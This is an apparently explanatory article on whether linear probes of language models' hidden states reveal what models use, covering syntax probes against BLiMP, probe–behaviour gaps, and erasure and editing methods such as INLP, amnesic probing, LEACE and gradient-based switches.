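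$$\Big|\, d_{ij} - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

The probe's guess is the tree that connects the words with the smallest total predicted distance, and its score is the share of correct links. This sentence has five links, so a guess with four right scores 80%. A variant, the orthogonal probe, restricts the matrix to a rotation or reflection followed by scaling. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on parsed English text and, for each model, used a layer where a probe of this kind worked best.

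They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. For example, a model should give "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" a higher probability than the same sentence with "donates". They then fitted a straight line to predict the models' BLiMP accuracy from their probe scores, with one data point per model. The table shows adjusted $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains after a correction that can make it slightly negative:

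| Probe | All of BLiMP | Subject–verb agreement | Filler–gap dependencies | Anaphor agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.007 | −0.033 | 0.268 |
| Orthogonal | 0.035 | 0.014 | −0.027 | 0.364 |
| Head-word | −0.033 | 0.041 | −0.028 | 0.005 |

No probe significantly predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark. Across its 13 areas of grammar, only the structural and orthogonal probes gave significant results, and only for anaphor agreement, which covers words such as "herself". Models with higher probe scores did slightly worse on subject–verb agreement, though not significantly.

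Even the anaphor result may not reflect syntax. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. This probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299. In the appendix, a version of it also significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy, which no syntax probe did, although the effect was small.

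They looked for a closer connection in four difficult sets of sentences by checking whether the structural probe found the one link that mattered, such as that between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time, which is about what we would expect if their results were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds the link in 80% of sentences and the model solves 60% of the pairs, they would agree by chance 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time.

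### Could the comparison have missed a real connection?

The probes may have tested for the wrong kind of tree. In "The plays have alarmed her", "plays" agrees with "have", but the probes' grammatical scheme links "plays" to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues removed such cases from the tests of individual links, and the results were still poor. But the comparison across models used scores for whole trees, in which most links are irrelevant to the point of grammar being tested.

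The models may also have been too similar for a correlation to show, since their overall BLiMP accuracies ranged only from about 78% to 86%. The structural probe's adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If the 32 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, are closely related.

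Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the anaphor result is an artifact of accuracies so close to the maximum, between about 93% and 100%. A narrow range of accuracies is a weaker explanation for filler–gap dependencies, where accuracy ranged from about 70% to 90% and the correlation was close to zero. It also does not explain the poor matches in the four difficult sets.

Alternatively, models may use grammar in a form these probes do not measure. To choose between "bark" and "barks", a model must represent whether the subject is singular or plural, but it may not need a syntax tree. Probes can also succeed without finding what the model uses. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two clearly different directions in a model's hidden states classified its errors with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy on a three-way task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)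 reports that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that affect the model's answers.

This last explanation is plausible, but it undermines the original inference. If a model can use grammar without a syntax tree that the probe can recover, the probe's score is a poor guide to how well the model handles grammar.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

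In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions about cause and effect. The questions gave evidence that contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

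Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when it answered yes or no to an ordinary question about cause, but 98.8% of the time when it chose between two causal directions labelled A and B. The model can therefore use the information in one answer format but fail to express it in another.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly coincided with the format of the question, so the probe may have scored well by detecting the format. They wrote more carefully controlled questions, and a probe on Qwen2.5-14B got all of them right. The model did too, so this result supports the probe but doesn't reproduce the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. When they left two other types of question out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, although the model answered every question of that type correctly, so a low probe score is no more reliable than a high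 one for predicting what a model does.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that linear probes can recover a grammatical distinction that a model often gets wrong. In "John told Mary to leave", the person who is to leave is Mary, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer only for "told". They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, and tested whether models chose the correct paraphrase. Qwen3-14B was right on 95.8% of items like "told" and 58.3% of items like "promised", while linear probes reached 100% on both.

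A probe could succeed here by recognising the verb, since "promised" always gives the same answer. Lu and colleagues therefore tested the probes on verbs they had not been trained on. For items like "promised", the probe still worked in the 14-billion-parameter model, but in the six smaller models its success depended largely on recognising particular verbs. The best evidence for a gap therefore comes from one model and 24 sentences.

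### An answer lost at the threshold

Information can also reach the output scores without changing the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.964.

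They then subtracted the model's logit for "no" from its logit for "yes". This difference reached 0.887 without a trained probe. It tended to be higher for valid conclusions but was always above zero, so the model always chose "yes". For example, if valid conclusions have differences of 5 and 4 and invalid ones have 3 and 2, a threshold of zero accepts all four, while a threshold of 3.5 accepts only the valid ones. Adjusting the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mostly by moving the differences closer to zero.

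Comparing the probe with the logit difference helps to locate a failure:

- If both separate right from wrong answers, the information reaches the output, and the threshold may be at fault.
- If only the probe does, the readout misses the information, as seems to have happened in the early Pythia snapshot.
- If neither does, there is no sign of linearly extractable information. This was nearly the case when the model had to track an ant over four to six moves on a grid. The probe reached 0.581 and the logit difference 0.538.

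On the logical task in Qwen3-4B, the probe scored 0.989, only slightly above the logit difference at 0.979. Some of what appears to be hidden knowledge is therefore already in the logits. The probe's success on the smaller model also did not come entirely from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible.

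### What survives into the logits

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much irrelevant information survives into the logits. They showed models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", with a one-word answer. Linear probes then had to identify other facts about the picture. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Input to the probe | Object's colour | Object's size | Average error in number of background objects |
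|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Two highest logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 35 highest logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| About 500 highest logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The two logits for "yes" and "no" contain little information about the object's colour, but roughly 35 logits contain nearly as much as the hidden state. Some questions mention the colour, which makes it easier to recover, but the probes also recovered properties that the question did not mention.

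Each logit measures the final hidden state along one direction, so two logits give only two measurements. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 logits with linearly independent readout rows determine it. The full set of logits can therefore preserve all the information in the final hidden state, even when the model's answer is a single word.

A claim that a model uses a property has to specify which output the property affects. For example, the colour of an object may slightly change the probabilities of hundreds of words that the model will almost never choose, without affecting its choice between "yes" and "no".

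### What a correlation can and cannot show

If probe scores correlated strongly with behaviour across models, they could help predict how similar models behave. The correlation would not show that the models use the probed property, because better models may do well on both the probe and the behavioural test for other reasons. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when models wrote out their conclusions. Probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states predicted whether a conclusion was correct with a score of 0.818, but ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, reached 0.947. Wrong answers were often just incomplete, so a probe could have detected incompleteness instead of faulty reasoning.

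A missing correlation is also limited evidence that models don't use what a probe measures. Suppose every model relies on the link between "dogs" and "bark" and represents it perfectly, but the models differ in how well they represent the other four links. Their tree scores would vary while their accuracy on this agreement test stayed the same, so the correlation would be zero even though every model used part of what the probe measured.

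The negative result from Agarwal and colleagues rules out treating these tree scores as a substitute for grammar tests, at least for models like the 32 they studied. It does not settle whether models use the syntax that probes find, although they argue that it "preempts" the question, because a property can be essential in every model without explaining the differences between them. To find out whether one of the 32 models uses a particular link, researchers would have to alter that link in the hidden states and see whether the model's choice of verb changes.

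## Can removing a property show that a model uses it?

If a decoder uses the subject's number to continue "The dogs near the gate", erasing number from its hidden states should make it give "bark" and "barks" similar probabilities. Switching the number from plural to singular should make "barks" more probable than "bark". In both cases the decoder should still predict a verb, because the experimenter has changed only one property. Blocking whole encoder outputs removes everything they hold, so it cannot isolate one property.

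Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace this reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that one event depends causally on another if it would occur with the other and would not occur without it. Researchers now measure how much an output changes. For an input $x$, an internal quantity $z$ and an output measure $m$, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

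Here $z_1$ is the value the model itself computes, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. Suppose "bark" normally gets 90% of the probability that the two verb forms share. If erasing grammatical number lowers this to 50%, the indirect effect is 0.4.

Setting $z$ is the hard part because nobody knows in advance where or how a model stores grammatical number. Experimenters therefore usually start from a probe.

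### Projecting out a probe's direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses linear probes to remove the property they detect:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the part of every state that lies along the classifier's weights. For a single weight vector $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $x$ with $x - (w \cdot x)\,w$. The classifier's score is then the same for every state.
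3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Suppose plural subjects produce the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 4), and singular subjects produce (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The linear classifier with the widest margin uses only the first coordinate, so $w = (1, 0)$. Projecting out this direction leaves (0, 0) and (0, 4) for the plurals, and (0, 0) and (0, −4) for the singulars. A new classifier can still label three of the four correctly by calling a state plural if its second coordinate is above 2. A second round of projection removes that coordinate too, so all four states become (0, 0) and lose all other information along with grammatical number.

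### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer's hidden states, passed the result to BERT's prediction layer, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, because the input included the word it had to predict.

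| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
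| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence by itself, because with only six properties a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be significant. Phrase boundaries show more clearly that models don't always use what a probe can extract, since a probe found them far more often than chance, yet removing them did no harm.

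The result for grammatical relations is much less informative than the large drop suggests. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the directions INLP chose. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on masked words, INLP removed a nominal 820 directions for this property, which is more than the states have. Both INLP and random removal therefore left nothing, and accuracy fell to 4.7% in each case.

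The masked test gives better evidence about part of speech. Removing the 12 tags lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. As expected, accuracy fell more on determiners (82.3% to 16.6%) and conjunctions (78.0% to 4.3%), where grammar narrows the choice to a few words, than on nouns (42.9% to 34.3%). BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final".

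A model may use a property even if removing it from one layer has no effect. Removing phrase boundaries from layers 5 to 7 of BERT reduced its accuracy at predicting masked words, so BERT may finish using this information before the last layer.

### When does every linear probe fail?

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for removing a property from the reach of linear probes. With $R$ for the hidden state and $Y$ for the property, the average state must be the same for every label:

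$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid Y = y] = \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{for every } y$$

Equivalently, no coordinate of the hidden state has any covariance with any label. The proof that this is sufficient is short:

1. A linear probe's scores for an average state are the average of its scores for the individual states.
2. Negative log-likelihood is convex in these scores. The probe's average loss on the states with one label is therefore at least the loss it would have on their average state.
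3. If the average states are all the same, the probe can do no better than one that ignores the hidden state and always gives the same probabilities.

The paper also proves the converse. If the averages differ, some linear probe has a lower loss than any constant prediction.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the hidden states as little as possible, in mean squared distance. It replaces each state $x$ with

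$$x - W^{+} P\, W \,(x - \mathbb{E}[R])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example above, this amounts to subtracting (1, 2) from every plural state and adding it to every singular one:

| Hidden state | Number | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
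|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Plural | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |
| (1, 4) | Plural | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | Singular | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, −4) | Singular | (0, −4) | (0, −2) |

Plural and singular subjects now produce the same two states, (0, 2) and (0, −2), so no probe can tell them apart. The difference between these states remains and could encode another property. INLP's second round would have destroyed that difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection based on averages guarded word vectors against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the words' neighbours less.

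The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not every measure of its performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance. Suppose three plural states score 1 and a fourth scores −3, while four singular states all score 0. Both groups average zero, but the plural state outranks the singular one in three out of four pairs.

*LEACE* repeats the amnesic experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 directions in 20 rounds and still left some information that a linear probe could extract, while LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when BERT could see the words, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. INLP's peak at layer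 6 therefore probably came from removing so many directions.

### Erasing at every layer

Later layers can sometimes reconstruct a property after its removal from one layer. *LEACE* therefore also erases part of speech from the input to every layer in turn, in decoders with up to 30 billion parameters. The comparison method, SAL, also removes all linearly extractable information but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. The losses are in bits per byte of text:

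| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The increases in loss are large, but they do not measure only the removal of that information. SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information but have very different effects. In Pythia 6.9B, LEACE also raised the loss to 0.9 bits above that of predicting from word frequencies alone. Missing information cannot explain this excess, so the edit must have disrupted the model in some other way.

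### Switching a value

If a model uses a property, deleting that property should make the model worse, but almost any damage could do the same. Switching the property tests a more distinctive prediction. General damage should push accuracy on the choice between "bark" and "barks" towards 50%, while a successful switch from plural to singular should push it towards 0%.

AlterRep, a counterfactual version of INLP, changes only the part of a hidden state that lies along the probes' directions, moving it to the other side of their boundaries. With one probe, it could turn the plural state (1, 4) into (−1, 4). The probe would classify this new state as singular, but it is far from the real singular states, (−1, 0) and (−1, −4).

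*MidSteer* (2026) describes a linear edit that reverses the covariance between the hidden states and a property, instead of reducing it to zero as LEACE does. In the example, the edit subtracts (2, 4) from each plural state. The state (1, 4) becomes (−1, 0) and (1, 0) becomes (−1, −4), both of which are singular states that occur in the example. Actual hidden states will rarely match so neatly, but the example shows why the direction that best separates two groups can be a poor one for moving a state from one group to the other.

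Gradient-based edits do not require the property to be encoded linearly. The experimenter trains a small neural network as the probe, then follows its gradient to change the hidden state until the probe predicts the other value. A limit on how far each coordinate can move keeps the edit small.

### What else does an edit change?

Properties often occur together in text, so removing one can remove part of another. For example, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raised this objection in *Probing classifiers are unreliable for concept removal and detection*, and *LEACE* cites their finding that INLP also damages useful features unrelated to its target.

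Elazar and colleagues had tried to check for such damage by restoring the property. They attached a vector encoding the correct label to each edited hidden state and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also removed other information. Even a full recovery doesn't rule out other damage, since the retrained layer may use the labels to compensate for it.

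Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that the critics tested only linear removal and asked whether a model could learn to use the property again after further training. That is a different question from whether the existing model already uses it.

Removing a property linearly can also leave nonlinear traces of it. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. LEACE has the same limitation. For example, if the property is whether two coordinates with random signs have the same sign, the average vector is already the same for both classes, so LEACE changes nothing and the property remains fully encoded.

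A model's later layers are nonlinear, so they might use nonlinear traces of a property that remain after its removal. In BERT, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers must have recovered part of speech from nonlinear traces or from BERT's marker tokens, which the edit did not change.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this problem by removing a property with the gradients of a nonlinear probe. But no method is guaranteed to remove every trace of a property without destroying the rest of the state. *LEACE* notes that methods designed for one type of nonlinear function have not protected well against others, and that information could in principle be present in encrypted form. Incomplete removal matters least just before the readout, which is linear, and most in early layers.

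Edits can also push hidden states outside the range that later layers have learned to handle. For example, *Shielded Representations* reports that repeated projection shrinks the states towards zero. The resulting errors would look like evidence that the model uses the removed property, much like the "spoofing" that Li and Janson found when they replaced parts of GPT-2.

The usual control removes the same number of random directions, but these may hold less of the hidden states' squared length. In BERT, 17 random directions hold an average of 17/768, or about 2%. The directions that separate parts of speech may hold much more, so removing them could disrupt the model more, whether or not it uses them. A fairer control would remove directions that are unrelated to the property but hold as much of the squared length. It also helps to make the smallest possible edit and to move states towards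 values that real inputs produce.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues measure how thoroughly an edit changes its target property and how little it changes others. After editing a hidden state, they apply validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit.

Completeness compares the validation probe's probabilities $\hat{P}$ with the ideal result $P^*$. For a switch, the ideal is a probability of 1 for the new value. For a removal, it is equal probabilities for all values. With $\delta$ for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, completeness is

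$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

For removals, they multiply the distance by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of possible values, so that the measure still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity compares the probabilities for a different property before and after the edit:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$, which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but not complete.

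Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject singular, and the validation probe then gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that a nearby noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is then about 0.82.

(This use of "selectivity" has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.)

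They tested six methods on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", should stay the same. The table gives the best reliability in the last layer for the three methods they ran on every model. FGSM is a gradient-based edit.

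| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| AlterRep (linear switch) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (nonlinear switch) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With every method, stronger settings made edits more complete but less selective. The nonlinear methods lost the least selectivity. They were more reliable than the linear methods at every layer of every model, except in BERT's last three layers, where AlterRep did best. Nonlinear validation probes might favour nonlinear edits, so Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear probes and found very similar results.

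More complete edits also changed the models' behaviour more. Switching the subject's number with strong settings cut BERT's accuracy on the task from 98.6% to nearly zero, as expected if BERT uses number to choose the verb. But in Pythia 160M, the gradient-based edits had their largest effect at settings stronger than the most reliable ones, where they also changed the nearby noun's number more. Researchers who choose the strongest edit may therefore overstate how much a model depends on the property.

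These scores cover one task and one property that should not change. An edit could score well and still damage tense, topic or anything else that Canby and colleagues did not probe. A small gradient-based change might also change several probes' predictions without making the state resemble those that real singular subjects produce. The effect on the model's own choice of verb makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

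*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested a later method on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. The method achieved perfect completeness and usually had higher reliability than AlterRep and the gradient-based edits, but FGSM was more selective on one set of sentences.

### Readable early, but when causal?

Changing a property along a probe's direction may have no effect even if the probe is almost perfect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested how this gap develops during training. The study used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight snapshots from step 1,000 to step 143,000. There were four types of task, some with distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation. For each combination, Xun measured three things:

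- Internal readability: how well a linear probe on one layer separates the answers, as an area under the ROC curve.
- Behavioural readability: how well the model's own logits separate them, by the same measure.
- Causal effect: how much the logit of the designated answer rises relative to its strongest competitor when the experimenter adds the probe's direction to the hidden state. Xun compared this with adding random directions of the same length, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, as a z-score.

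The probes scored at least 0.990 from the first snapshot onwards in every model. The models' own logits took much longer to reach high scores, rising from 0.534 to 0.968 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters and from 0.524 to 0.909 in the largest, which passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. This fits He and colleagues' finding that an early Pythia snapshot encoded the subject's number but did not use it to choose a verb.

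Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, where the z-score stayed between −2 and 2. Four of the other five z-scores were negative, from −2.43 to −2.68, all in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was 2.49, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect had disappeared by the next snapshot. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about two of 48 would fall outside the range −2 to 2 by chance.

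Xun also reports that the typical size of the hidden states' component along the probe's direction grew 2- to 57-fold during training. At the final snapshots of the three largest models, the effect of the edit was at most about 0.11% of that size. This percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in logits by a length in hidden-state space. The edit also became smaller relative to the component. In the largest model, the typical component grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so an added vector of length 1 was about 26 times its size at first and less than half its size at the end. Xun tried other strengths and found no greater effect.

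The experiment may also have been too insensitive to detect an effect in the largest models. No effect exceeded 0.016 logits, while the study's estimate of measurement noise was 0.029 for the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 for the one with 12 billion. An effect of that size would have been undetectable in those two models. Repeating the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2 supported the same conclusion, but Xun rates this support as weak.

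The title says that representations become readable "before they become causal", but the study never finds a lasting causal effect. It supports a lag between what a probe can extract and what the model's logits reveal. Its causal test shows that adding this particular direction rarely helps. The models may still use the property, because the direction a probe relies on can differ from the one along which the hidden states change, as (1, 0) and (1, 2) do in the example above. Erasing or reversing the difference between the average states at each snapshot would better test when the models begin to use the property.
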